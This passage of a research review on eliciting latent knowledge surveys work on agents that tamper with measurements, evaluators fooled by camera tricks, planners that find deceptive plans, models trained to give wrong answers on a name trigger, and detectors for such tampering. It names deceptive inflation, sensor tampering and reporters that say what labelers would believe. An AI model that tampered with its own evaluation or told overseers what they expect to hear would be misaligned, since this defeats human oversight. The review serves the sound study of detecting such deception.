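Training on the labeler's judgments optimizes for J_obs. If the resulting policy maximizes J_obs but not J, it has a higher J_obs and a lower J than a policy that maximizes J but not J_obs. Its O − U must therefore be larger, which requires a higher O, a lower U, or both.

Lang and colleagues call a higher O combined with a higher J_obs "deceptive inflation." Suppose the best possible controller protects the diamond in 90% of episodes, and the labeler can always tell whether it succeeded. Then J and J_obs are both 0.9. A controller that always raises the screen and lets the robber take the diamond has a J of 0, but if the labeler is 99% sure that the diamond is safe, its J_obs is 0.99, so training on the labeler's judgments favors this controller over the first.

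A lower U together with a lower J is called overjustification. Suppose a cage always protects the diamond, but the room is dark, so the labeler is only 80% sure the diamond is safe. J is 1 and J_obs is 0.8. Floodlights would make the labeler certain but lower J by 0.1, so J and J_obs would both be 0.9. Training selects the floodlights because they raise J_obs, even though the owner would be better off without them. The agent has told the labeler nothing false, so a test for deception alone would miss this loss.

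The theorem concerns averages and optimal policies, so it does not establish whether training would find the screen, or how quickly.

### When a vision model is the judge

Robot researchers now often use a vision model instead of a person to evaluate the clips. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robot policies trained on scores from one such model, Robometer. Robometer could give a high score even when the robot performed the right action on the wrong object, such as stacking a block the instruction hadn't named. Training made these mistakes more common in one of the stacking setups.

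The researchers used the simulation's state to correct the score. After each attempt, they copied the state and moved every object that the instruction did not name back to where it had started. They then rendered new pictures and scored them with the same Robometer. If the robot had stacked the wrong block, the new pictures no longer showed a stack. Three training runs with this corrected reward ended with no wrong stacks and raised the success rate from 19% to 82%.

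In a task with drawers, policies trained on the corrected reward ended with about 8 percentage points fewer wrong-object failures. On a physical robot, policies trained this way in simulation had 13.3 ± 10 points fewer such failures than those trained on the original scores, and the same success rate. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged other drawers.

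Here too, the picture contained the evidence: the wrong block was in view, but the vision model gave it too little weight. This makes the case closer to the robot hand than to the screen in the vault, where even the closest study of the footage would not reveal the theft. The researchers also used full state access for more than scoring, since they edited the world to help an unreliable vision model judge better.

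Misleading episodes can also occur without any optimization. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) ran a scripted robot controller in a physics engine and disturbed the scene so that the robot sometimes missed. It kept only the episodes that the robot's own check had marked as successes, then tested how well detectors could find the false successes from video or from joint-sensor readings. The true outcomes came from the simulation's state, which the detectors never received. This is a convenient way to produce cases where the check and the true outcome disagree, but the failures were not selected for being hard to detect. Judging by the REALab detector, accuracy on such accidental failures may not last once an agent trains against the detector.

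Even with the full state available, the program that scores it can be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) audits the success checks in simulated benchmarks for robot manipulation, using targeted simulations and images from several angles. It found that some checks counted failed attempts as successes and others rejected successful ones. Repairing the checks and rescoring published robot runs changed the success rates. A researcher who builds a vault should therefore test the truth function on difficult episodes before concluding that a reporter that disagrees with it is wrong.

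### What did the agents know?

These experiments compared an agent's behavior with the log. They did not involve training a reporter on a predictor's internal computation and asking it what had happened. If an agent blocks a camera, that shows that blocking increases its reward, but not that the agent knows the evaluator is mistaken.

Armstrong points out that an agent can learn the camera trick by trial and error without knowing anything about the watching program. In Gwern's account of the DQN, random moves occasionally put a block in the bottom row and then several blocks in the hole, the extra reward makes those moves slightly more likely, and the process repeats. The network only has to learn that boards with a block in that row tend to lead to more reward. It may contain nothing that represents the camera's view, in which case a direct translator would have no answer to the question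 "Can the watcher see the hole?"

An agent that plans can find the trick by searching a model of the world, without ever having tried it, but only if the model includes what the camera does. Gwern expects a planner whose model leaves out the watcher to look safe, then change abruptly when the model improves or the planner can search further ahead. Armstrong later programmed an example. His *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version* reports that the robot had the right values for the most efficient plan at a search depth of 32, and could find deceptive plans from any starting position at a depth of 45. However, one commenter on the page recalled that under the rules as written, the best move was to do what the humans wanted.

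The SmartVault's controller also searches through predicted outcomes, so a planner in the block world would model it more closely than a DQN would. To test reporting as well, a researcher could train a predictor on the robot's moves and the camera's view of the bottom row, then ask it how many blocks are in the hole. A labeler who sees only that row would answer "none" when a block obstructs the view. For training to reward counting the blocks, the researcher would have to make them stay in the hole (they vanish in Gwern's version) and sometimes remove the obstruction so that the camera showed how many were there.

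## What happened when the diamond vault was written as a computer program?

Roger and colleagues turned the vault into thousands of short Python programs. In each one, the vault is an object that holds a list, which starts with a single item, a diamond. Two blocks of code, called the protector and the robber, then run, and both can change the list and other parts of the program. The diamond counts as safe if it is still in the list when both have finished, so anyone can find the true answer by running the program.

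Three measurements replace the camera. The last lines of the program print the greatest shine and hardness of anything in the vault, and a description of the contents. A diamond has a shine of 5, a hardness of 5 and the description "Diamond", so a measurement is positive if it matches the diamond's value. The predictor is a language model that reads the program without its printed output and learns to predict the three results.

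In one honest example, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list. The robber removes the last item, the glass, so the diamond stays. All three measurements are positive because the diamond is still there, which makes this a real positive.

In a faked example, the protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list. It also replaces the function that reports the greatest shine with one that always returns 5, and the function that describes the vault with one that always mentions a diamond. The robber again removes the last item, which this time is the diamond. The measurements are the same as before, which makes this a fake positive.

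### How the programs were generated

Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy and 76 hard templates for actions. A template is code with blanks, and filling them in different ways gives thousands of possible actions. The easy templates never make the measurements positive when the diamond is gone. The hard ones can add decoys, replace Python's print function, or swap the whole vault for a lookalike.

Each program combines one to four protector actions with three to five robber actions. The generator sometimes puts an action inside a condition or turns it into a comment, which Python ignores, so a suspicious line doesn't always have an effect.

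The 5,000 trusted training programs use only easy templates, and the diamond is safe in half of them. The 20,000 untrusted programs mix easy and hard templates in these proportions:

| Untrusted programs | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Real positives (all measurements positive, diamond safe) | 40% | 8,000 |
| Fake positives (all measurements positive, diamond gone) | 10% | 2,000 |
| All measurements negative | 35% | 7,000 |
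| Some positive, some negative | 15% | 3,000 |

A detection technique may use every program's measurements and information about which programs are trusted, but not about which of the 10,000 untrusted positives are fake. The researchers made eight versions of the dataset, each without a random quarter of the hard actions, to see how much the results depended on the choice of templates.

The predictor was the 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, a model trained on code. It was the smallest model tested that predicted the measurements accurately. On new untrusted programs, it rated a positive result above a negative one in at least 93% of random pairs.

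### The simple baselines

Each score is again the share of random pairs in which a technique rates the real positive above the fake one, so guessing gives 0.5.

One simple baseline trains the whole model on the trusted programs to predict whether all three measurements are positive. Another trains it on all 25,000 programs to predict each measurement and whether all three are positive. The second baseline is just the predictor, but it could still do better than chance if tampering made it less confident.

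The researchers also froze the predictor and trained a new linear probe on only the trusted programs. This most closely matches the baseline strategy in the original vault story, because the probe could learn to track either the diamond or the measurements, which always agree in its training data.

### Four techniques that did better

The best technique on the vault was probing for evidence of tampering, which uses the 3,000 programs whose measurements contradict each other. If the vault has a diamond's shine and hardness but its description doesn't mention one, theft alone can't explain the measurements. The researchers trained a linear probe on the frozen predictor to tell these programs from the trusted ones, leaving out all other untrusted programs. They hoped the predictor would represent successful tampering much as it represents failed tampering, so they applied the probe to programs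 with three positive measurements, where it scored 0.93.

Dirtiness probing trains a probe to tell trusted positives from all untrusted positives, both real and fake, and doesn't require contradictory measurements. Both kinds of untrusted positive contain unfamiliar code, but the fake ones may differ more from the trusted programs. If so, the probe will classify the fake ones as untrusted with more confidence. This method scored 0.91.

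Exclusion fine-tuning again trains the model itself. The model still learns to predict each single measurement on all programs, but it learns to predict "all three positive" only from trusted programs and from untrusted programs with at least one negative measurement. It therefore never sees an example in which tampering makes that answer correct. The researchers hoped this would make the answer depend on the internal feature for the diamond that the model also uses on trusted programs, rather than on signs of tampering. The technique scored 0.89. But dropping all 10,000 untrusted positives from training scored 0.90, so the researchers doubt that their explanation accounts for the result.

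Probing after concept erasure tries to remove what the measurements show before looking for the truth. The researchers averaged the predictor's internal activity over the untrusted programs with three positive measurements, averaged it over the other untrusted programs, and took the difference. If d is this difference scaled to length one, they replaced each program's activity z with

z − (z · d)d.

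This removes the part of z that lies along d, the direction a linear probe would use to detect whether all measurements are positive. They then trained a probe on the trusted programs, where a positive label also means that the diamond is safe. The technique beat the simple baselines and outperformed the tampering and dirtiness probes in datasets where fake positives were common relative to real ones.

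Roger and colleagues set a ceiling by training on the true labels, once training only a linear probe and once training the whole model. Training the whole model gives a looser ceiling because the model can learn representations that the predictor never had. Their paper is inconsistent about how close the four techniques came to the probe trained on the true labels. According to its results section, none came close, but according to its summary table, all four did. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the team's post announcing the paper, matches the results section. No score can exceed 1, so the tampering probe was at most 0.07 below the ceiling, but it still put 7 pairs in 100 in the wrong order.

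A developer would also need to set a cutoff score for rejecting programs without having true labels. The researchers plotted the scores of all positive programs, fitted two overlapping bell curves, and treated the curve centered on lower scores as the fakes. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes, and actually let through 3.8% with the tampering probe and 3.5% with the dirtiness probe. This worked because the fakes formed one cluster, and the researchers warn that real data may contain several.

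The scores changed little when the team replaced Python's keywords and common words with random letters, or when it tested the detectors on hard actions absent from training. Smaller models trained on less code did worse, and their results depended heavily on which templates the dataset left out. These tests don't address whether hand-written templates make tampering too easy to spot.

### Detecting tampering is not the same as finding the diamond

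Suppose the protector fakes the shine reading, but the robber never gets the diamond. The measurements are positive and the diamond is safe, so an honest reporter should say "safe", while a tampering detector would raise an alarm. Roger and colleagues kept such programs in the training set but left them out of the test set. They wanted to remove an agent's incentive to tamper, and either kind of detector works for that.

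Omitting these programs is a serious gap in a test of honest reporting. A probe could score well by recognizing replaced functions, even with no information about the diamond, just as the screen detector in the invented gridworld would have scored well if no screened diamond had been safe. The gap is easy to fix because the true answers for the omitted programs are available.

Roger and colleagues expect tampering to be easier to find than hidden knowledge in general, because tampering can produce contradictory measurements, which honest failure rarely does. If an agent hacks one of two cameras, their footage conflicts, but if it honestly tries to protect the diamond and fails, both cameras show an empty pedestal. They acknowledge that some kinds of tampering may leave no trace even when they fail. The approach also can't distinguish successful tampering from the AI defending the measurements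 against someone else's attempt.

The team's other datasets suggest that the techniques' success depends heavily on this sign. In one, the model judges whether a function is correct, and the measurements are test results. A function with an ordinary bug often passes some tests and fails others, so contradictory results are weak evidence of tampering, and no technique beat the simple baselines. In another, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that must either earn a profit or fool its auditors. Contradictory audits are evidence of tampering there, and the tampering probe did best, though it scored far below the nearly perfect ceiling. The probe also beat the baselines on a third dataset, about edited texts, where contradictions can arise by chance. Roger and colleagues could not say whether the techniques or the datasets caused the failures.

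The fakes in all four datasets were also fixed in advance. No agent searched for programs that would get past a detector, as the agent in REALab did when it learned to move its blocks a little at a time.

### Learning two answers at once

Later researchers have reported higher scores on the vault, mostly with the original technique. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, repeated the tampering probe and got 0.985 on the vault, compared with the 0.95 they list for the earlier work. On the stories they got 0.961, up from 0.86. They suspect that small differences in how they trained the predictor explain the change, and they warn against comparing the two sets of numbers directly.

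The trusted programs fit two concepts equally well, "the diamond is safe" and "the measurements are positive", so their own method, ACE, tries to learn both rather than relying on training to pick the right one. It trains two classifiers on the same trusted labels. At each step, it also finds the untrusted programs on which they disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently there. A diamond in the vault nearly always makes all three measurements positive, so real disagreements occur only when the measurements are positive but the diamond is gone. The classifier that answers "gone" in these cases is the one to keep.

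ACE scored within 0.01 of the tampering probe on the vault without using any measurements from the untrusted programs. It could therefore help where failed tampering leaves no contradictions to learn from. But it needs an estimate of how often the two concepts disagree. Daniels and colleagues set the minimum at 10%, and about 10% of the untrusted programs were fake positives. The owner of a real vault wouldn't know this figure, and the method is sensitive to it. The classifiers can also learn to disagree about an unrelated feature that happens to fit the trusted labels.

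### Asking whether the diamond appears for the normal reason

Roger and colleagues drew on a more ambitious idea from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes looking at why a predictor expects to see a diamond. The method has three steps:

1. Collect episodes in which the diamond appears to be safe and really is.
2. Find an explanation, based on the predictor's weights and its inputs, of why it predicts such a coherent picture in those episodes, with several cameras agreeing and nothing changing from frame to frame.
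3. When the predictor forecasts the same picture in a new episode, check whether that explanation still accounts for the forecast.

In ARC's example, the picture normally stays the same because the camera keeps receiving light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, the picture stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The normal explanation no longer applies, even though nobody labeled the swap or thought of it beforehand. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the general principle that readings are normally coherent because they reflect something coherent in the world, but after tampering they are coherent because somebody designed them to be.

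Ordinary anomaly detection flags unusual inputs, so it would flag many of the real positives in the vault dataset, which also contain code that never occurs in the trusted set. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags unusual processing, so an unfamiliar program should pass if the model predicts positive measurements for the same reason as it does on the trusted set.

ARC also suggested testing the idea in simulated worlds. One is a Game of Life board of 100 by 100 cells, with sensors at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75). In training, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally, has traveled from one to the other. In a test episode, two separate gliders might hit the sensors with the same timing, so identical readings would have a different cause. ARC expected that simply training a classifier would solve toy problems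 like this one, but it thought a solution based on detecting the unusual mechanism would have a good chance of working in harder cases too.

The main obstacle when ARC proposed this was that nobody had an adequate definition of "explanation" for a neural network, and ARC thought it quite possible that no method could find the explanations even with a definition. As a rougher substitute, experiments have recorded a model's internal activity on trusted examples and flagged new examples whose activity is statistically unusual.

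### Models trained to err on cue

To test such detectors, a researcher needs a model that reaches its answers in two ways and a record of which way it used each time. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 such models by training eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared with the question and to make a systematic error when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 34 + 21 = 65.

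Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on the models' internal activity for Alice's questions, then applied them to Bob's. Probes on the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer when the model gave Bob's wrong one. The researchers compared the probes' scores with a floor, the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and a ceiling, the score of a probe trained on the truth for Alice's questions. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

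In a harder test, the probes learned only from the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name, and had to answer the hardest quarter, with Bob's. The best probe averaged 0.79, which closed 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. In later layers, probes sometimes copied the model's wrong output instead. Two reporters trained on the same labels can therefore be honest or dishonest depending on which layer they read.

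For anomaly detection, Mallen and colleagues collected the probes' outputs from every layer into a list x for each question. From Alice's easy questions they computed the average list μ and a matrix Σ describing how the entries vary together. The anomaly score for a new question is

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

which measures the distance from the average, with less weight on directions in which the trusted examples already vary a lot. Used to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions, the best versions were right in 95% of random pairs.

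That result looks less impressive in light of *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025). Every trusted example had contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was missing. The researchers retrained models with 16 names that call for correct answers and 16 that call for errors, and tested the detectors on names that weren't in the trusted examples. Detection became harder or stayed the same on every task but one.

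No detector worked across all models and tasks. Averaged over tasks, the best detector that saw only trusted data scored 0.852 on the model Mistral 7B and 0.762 on the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Arithmetic was easy for the detectors, but on the other subjects the average detector did close to chance on Llama. Llama had failed to learn the errors in some of these subjects, which left nothing to detect. It had learned the errors in questions about sentiment and city populations, but the detectors still did badly on them.

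Alice and Bob often give the same answer, and the detectors found Bob about as easily in those cases as when the answers differed. The best detector for Mistral scored 0.860 where the two agree and 0.836 where they differ. Mechanistic anomaly detection should work this way, since Bob reaches even his correct answers by a faulty rule. But a detector that merely recognizes which sort of character is speaking would produce the same pattern, and it would also flag many true answers.

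### What changes when researchers install the error

Mallen and colleagues trained their models on the correct answers whenever Alice was present. This directly encouraged the models to represent "the true answer to this question", which gave the probes a well-defined representation to find. They consider this an advantage over the vault dataset, because developers will want to oversee models that already know a great deal. However, it also makes their probes' success weaker evidence about a predictor that has learned only from measurements. Training encourages the vault predictor to represent the diamond only to the extent that this helps it predict shine, hardness and a line of text.

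An installed error also comes with a trigger that the researchers chose, and the model has to detect that trigger to behave as trained. Its internal activity must therefore differ with and without the trigger, whether or not anything resembling deception occurs. A reporter that had drifted into telling people what they would believe might show no such difference, because it would always use the same procedure.

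Training a model to give wrong answers does not show whether ordinary training would produce them. Roger and colleagues introduced the tampering deliberately but did not train any reporter to be fooled by it. Their probe trained on trusted programs could have learned to track either the diamond or the measurements, so its result is evidence about which of the two training tends to favor. The models with Alice and Bob are better suited to testing whether developers could recover the truth from a model that already gives false answers.

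### The 2026 stress tests

Both kinds of experiment give the reporter fairly favorable conditions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed some of those conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested methods that look for the truth in a language model without any labels, and methods that learn from easy labeled questions before moving to hard ones. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges.

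One challenge was to add a feature that is more salient to the model than truth. When a math prompt included a statement that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. With extra punctuation, most lost less than 5. When the researchers asked whether political claims were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the claims by political leaning instead. This is close to the fear behind ELK, because a model may also represent what a labeler would believe more easily than what is true.

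The researchers also tested whether methods trained on data that was 99% or 100% safe could tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. Only one method scored above 0.75, a probe trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B version. By comparison, a tenth of the vault's untrusted programs are fake positives, and a further 15% have the contradictory measurements used to train the tampering probe. A careful developer might have far fewer examples of either.

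The remaining challenge mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions intermediate scores. Some methods ranked the math solutions well, with ranking scores above 0.8, but all of them scored the opinions nearly as confidently as the math. Combining several probes, or combining label-free training with easy labeled questions, helped in some cases but did not solve any of the three challenges.

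## Are simulated worlds too simple for the failure to arise?

Canavan and colleagues made the truth harder to find by adding a more salient feature. A small simulated world may make the truth easier to find, so a reporter could learn to answer honestly just because honest answers are so easy to work out.

### What each reporter has to contain

Suppose training favors the simpler of two reporters that match the labels equally well. The direct translator has to contain a mapping from the predictor's concepts to the labeler's, and the human simulator has to contain a model of the labeler. Which reporter training produces then depends on whether the mapping or the model is more complex.

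In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano hoped that there is some simple way to translate a model's picture of the world into ordinary language. He gave the case against this hope in *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, where he compared two ways of answering a question:

imitation: Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

translation: Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

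Here q is the question, ω is what the observer saw, and s is a possible history of the world. O(s) is what the observer would see in that history, and P is the human's probability distribution over histories. The function Answer turns beliefs about the world into words. The primed symbols belong to the AI's model, and c converts histories in that model into histories in the human's model.

The AI has to learn its own model, P′ and O′, anyway to make predictions. Imitation also requires the human's model, P and O, while translation requires c, which links the two models. If people form their picture of the world by looking for simple accounts that fit what they see, as they may, then P is already about as short as it can be, but there is no similar pressure on c to be short. Christiano admitted that the argument felt shaky. The AI's model and c together nearly determine the human's model,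 so the bits used to specify c might save as many bits elsewhere. He wanted someone to work through specific examples.

There is also an intuitive reason to expect an honest reporter. To report on one concept, a translator needs only the function that defines it, while an imitator needs all the human's concepts, the relationships among them and a way to reason with them. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing complexity, and even training a separate reporter for each question, which would make translation simpler still. In tests with a vault, the reporter already answers only one question about one diamond.

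The penalty stops working if the predictor is big enough. The penalty for imitating the labeler stays the same as the predictor grows, because the labeler hasn't changed, but the penalty for translating can keep rising as the translation gets longer. Their example is a reporter that counts the people in a room. If the predictor represents molecules instead of rigid bodies, or atoms or fields instead of molecules, the function that picks out a person may grow at each finer level. They concede that the example isn't particularly realistic, and that this growth could not continue forever because the physical world has finite complexity.

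If this argument is right, small worlds also make proposed remedies look better than they are. Several of the counterexamples that the Alignment Research Center gave to entries in its contest assume that a human simulator is much simpler and faster than a direct translator. One of them is a human simulator scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can recognize it or adapt it to another task. Scrambling reduces the simulator's advantage, so the scrambled version can beat the direct translator only if the plain version had a large advantage. In a world where the plain version has no advantage, a method can pass the test even though this counterexample would defeat it elsewhere.

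The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues doesn't settle whether simulated worlds are too simple for the failure to arise, because the theorem doesn't depend on the size of the world. Their running example has just three weather measurements.

### The Game of Life example

Christiano and colleagues work through one example in enough detail to compare the costs. It uses the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. Each cell of the grid has eight neighbors, and the three rules are:

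1. A live cell with two or three live neighbors survives.
2. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive.
3. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

The rules are short but the grid can be any size, so a world can be simple to describe and still have an enormous number of parts. The example depends on both properties.

The imagined humans see cell counts for blocks of 1,000 by 1,000, and explain them with this list of objects:

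| Type | Live cells | Behavior | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Collisions between objects |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active decays into it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active decays into it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers | Active decays into it on 1% of steps |
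| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | Active emits it on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves horizontally or vertically | Active emits it on 0.1% of steps |

D is the glider, a pattern of five cells that returns to the same shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. The imagined humans know nothing about this shape. When they see one block's count fall by five and its neighbor's rise by five, they conclude that a D has crossed from the first block to the second.

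In the 2021 report's code, the direct translator calls convert_pattern to get the cell pattern for an object such as D, then looks for that pattern in the predictor's histories of the grid. The human simulator passes the block counts from each history to human_inference, which lists the object histories that could explain them.

The printed code for human_inference calls predictor_prior(), the predictor's distribution over histories of cells. It should evidently call human_prior(), the humans' distribution over histories of objects, which the report defines just before this and never uses. A test built from the code as printed would give the labeler the predictor's correct model of the world, and so remove the mistakes that come from a wrong model.

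The translator's description has to include the pattern for each object, and a pattern with twice as many cells takes about twice as long to write down. The imitator's description has to include how objects behave, in something like the table above. If E had 1,300 cells instead of 13, its row would need two more digits. Christiano and colleagues say that this length grows more slowly than the number of cells, but they don't give a formula. With large enough objects, the patterns take more space than the table.

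The translator's computing time also grows in proportion to the size of an object's pattern, because it has to check every cell of the pattern to find the object in a history. The imitator has to check which histories of objects fit the counts. The report assumes that people in a world of larger objects would also see in coarser blocks, so that the number of counts to explain grows more slowly than the number of cells. Without this assumption, a large object would cover many blocks, and the imitator would also have more counts to explain.

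Even with the assumption, imitation may become faster than translation only when the simulated world is very large. Suppose the humans recognize seven types of object, each able to start in any of 100 places. One object then has 700 possibilities, and five have about 1.4 trillion. An imitator that listed them all, as the printed code does, could take longer than a translator checking a pattern of a trillion cells. Real people take shortcuts instead, and an imitator would copy those shortcuts.

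The claim about description length has a weakness too, because a pattern can be much shorter to specify than to write out. A program could find the glider by trying all 512 ways to fill a 3-by-3 square and keeping one that moves diagonally. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar idea for real concepts, in which a reporter might store a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are hard, sparkly and rare, and search the predictor for something that fits. They have not found a way to stop the search from returning the human simulator, which fits the same facts. Trying every arrangement also quickly becomes hopeless as the square grows, since a 20-by-20 square has 2^400 arrangements.

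The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* returns to this world with scientists who see only two sensors, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. They notice that the second sensor fires 100 steps after the first about a hundred times as often as expected by chance. In a world this small, they could inspect an explanation of the pattern and work out that a glider is five particular cells. The Center doubts that this would work for systems with trillions of parameters. It had also hoped that the simplest explanation of the readings would single out gliders and ignore rarer causes, but it doesn't think it always does.

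### Soup that looks like a still life

Mark Xu, who coauthored the 2021 report, described an earlier version in *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which he later marked as obsolete. The humans in it have a camera with 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Each pixel gives the number of live cells in a square 10 million cells wide. The camera takes one frame every 100 million steps, so a glider crosses two and a half pixels between frames.

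These humans recognize gliders, still life (which never changes) and "soup" (their name for everything that churns unpredictably). Soup can grow, shrink, settle into still life or throw off gliders. The humans know roughly how often each of these happens, but not why.

Xu then imagines a soup that regulates its own cell count. Every pixel stays constant, so a human and a reporter that imitates the human would both call it still life. The mistake matters if the humans have built thick walls of still life to protect a glider. An adversary could turn part of a wall into self-regulating soup, get through it and knock the glider off course while the picture still showed an intact wall. A direct translator would report that part of the wall was soup.

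The later report counts the humans' picture of the world as part of the complexity of imitation, but Xu does not. Because the questions are about soup and gliders, he assumes that the model has to learn that picture just to answer them. It has to learn the real world too, because people wrote the training answers with hindsight and the humans' picture alone couldn't produce them. Imitation then needs only a few extra bits to connect the two, while translation needs the whole mapping from cells to objects. If Xu is right, imitation could be simpler than translation even in quite small worlds.

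Neither version is practical to run at the scale described. Xu's camera covers 10^20 cells, so simulating the world takes 10^28 cell updates between frames. A computer that made 10^18 updates a second, one by one, would need about 300 years to reach the second frame. Any test researchers run will use a far smaller world.

### An invented crossover

Suppose a diamond is a pattern of n cells, translation takes n bits to describe, and imitation takes 200 + 10√n bits. The 200 bits describe the labeler's basic way of reasoning, and the 10√n bits describe what the labeler has to know about larger objects. These formulas are invented, and only their general shape comes from the Game of Life argument.

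| Cells in the pattern | Translation | Imitation | Simpler reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 bits | 250 bits | Direct translator |
| 400 | 400 bits | 400 bits | Tie |
| 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 1,200 bits | Human simulator |

If training always finds the reporter with the shorter description, a researcher who works with 25-cell patterns will get an honest one every time. Repeating the experiment at that size wouldn't reveal that the same preference produces imitation at 10,000 cells.

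A dishonest result at 25 cells would be more informative, because translation was simple to specify and training still didn't produce it. But this holds only if the labeler was hard to imitate, and in simulated worlds it often isn't. A hand-written rule that checks one cell of one picture might take 10 bits to specify in a world of any size. Imitation would then be simpler than translation for every pattern of more than 10 cells, including the 25-cell one. A more elaborate labeler raises the number of cells at which the two reporters are equally complex. If its basic reasoning takes 2,000 bits instead of 200, that number is 2,500.

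The size of the world is therefore a poor guide by itself to whether the failure will arise. A small world with a toy labeler can favor imitation just as a huge world with human labelers might, and a researcher can choose whether to test a setup that favors imitation or one that favors honest answers. Christiano considered a related remedy in *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*. If AI assistants helped people gather more sophisticated observations, the labeling process might become so complicated that answering honestly would be simpler than imitating it. He suspected that an imitator could still find a simple way to predict the labels without modeling every detail of the process.

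### Penalizing computing time

Christiano and colleagues found penalizing computing time more promising than penalizing complexity. To answer a single question, a human simulator may have to work through the human's entire picture of the world, while a direct translator can look up the answer in the predictor. The lookup becomes slow if the predictor has, say, 10^13 nodes and the answer depends on many of them. But the predictor finishes its computation before the reporter starts, and only the translator can reuse the result. The translator's advantage might keep growing as predictors get larger.

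The penalty depends on the labeler having a hard problem to solve, which a small vault doesn't provide. If the labeler only has to check the last picture for a diamond, the translator has no difficult work to save. A test in such a world could make the penalty look useless when it would help in a larger one, so simplicity here biases the result against honesty.

A useful test needs questions that the labeler can answer with a lot of work and that the predictor has already worked out. For instance, the labeler might have to reconstruct a robber's route through a large building from a few door sensors, while the predictor has tracked the robber throughout. Making the problem as hard as possible doesn't help. If an answer depends on breaking a strong cipher, both reporters may fail, and the direct translator gains no advantage.

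A variation on the idea also counts the time the predictor spends computing whatever the reporter reads. If a robber takes the diamond halfway through an episode, an honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft, but a human simulator has to wait for the whole predicted video in case a clue appears near the end.

Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which the robber tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, it is settled that no human will believe the diamond is gone, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as either the truth or the human's belief is settled would output "safe" at that point. Training could produce such a reporter if stopping early had ever helped on the training data.

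The 11-by-11 vault can reproduce this counterexample if it is changed so that the screen never falls. Raising the screen at step 1 then settles what the labeler will say, but the robber doesn't reach the pedestal until step 7, and the controller can still lower the cage in the meantime. The researcher can therefore give the predictor several steps of computation between the raising of the screen and the robber's arrival, and see when the reporter stops. The counterexample depends on the order of events, which a small world can reproduce as well as a large one.

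### Does training prefer the shorter description?

The crossover depends on training finding whichever reporter has the shorter description, but gradient descent doesn't measure description length. It moves in small steps from random weights, so it may settle on a long solution that it can reach gradually and never find a short one. A network of fixed size also has the same number of weights whichever reporter it implements.

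Developers can add a penalty, but they have to choose what to measure. The sample code from Christiano and colleagues adds 0.1 times the sum of the reporter's squared weights to the loss, and they say this is probably not the most realistic choice. Small weights don't always mean a short description. A reporter might spread a complicated rule over thousands of tiny weights, while a simple rule might need a few large ones.

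What a reporter learns first may depend more on how strongly the predictor's activity represents each feature than on which reporter is simpler. Mallen and colleagues' probes, for instance, could learn either the truth or the model's false output from the same labels, depending on the layer. Even if a direct translator is simpler by any reasonable measure, training could still produce a reporter that describes the picture if the layer being read represents the picture more strongly than the diamond.

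Training must favor simplicity to some degree, however, or we would have no reason to expect a reporter to generalize sensibly at all. Christiano and colleagues mention a reporter that answers correctly until a certain year and then says "banana" to everything. It fits the training data perfectly, but they expect any realistic form of regularization to exclude it because the exception is arbitrary. Neither the direct translator nor the human simulator contains anything so arbitrary, so we can't use that kind of preference to predict which of the two we will get.

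In a small world with only a few hundred distinct situations, a reporter can memorize the right label for each. Its answers in disagreement cases then depend on which memorized situation looks most similar, so its score is little evidence of either translation or imitation.

### A world without people

A reporter could use the model of people inside a predictor trained on the real world, but a predictor trained on a gridworld with only a robber and a diamond has no such model.

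With the invented formulas, borrowing could reverse the outcome. Suppose that it takes 24 bits to locate and use the predictor's model of the labeler, whatever the size of the pattern. Imitation is then simpler than translation for every pattern of more than 24 cells. In the 25-cell world, where translation was simpler by 225 bits without borrowing, imitation is now simpler by one bit.

Christiano had focused on this kind of borrowing in an earlier post, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*. He hoped to remove the bias toward predicting human answers by using the honest part of the model to help specify what the humans are like. The complexity added by the honest part would then be offset by a simpler specification of the humans.

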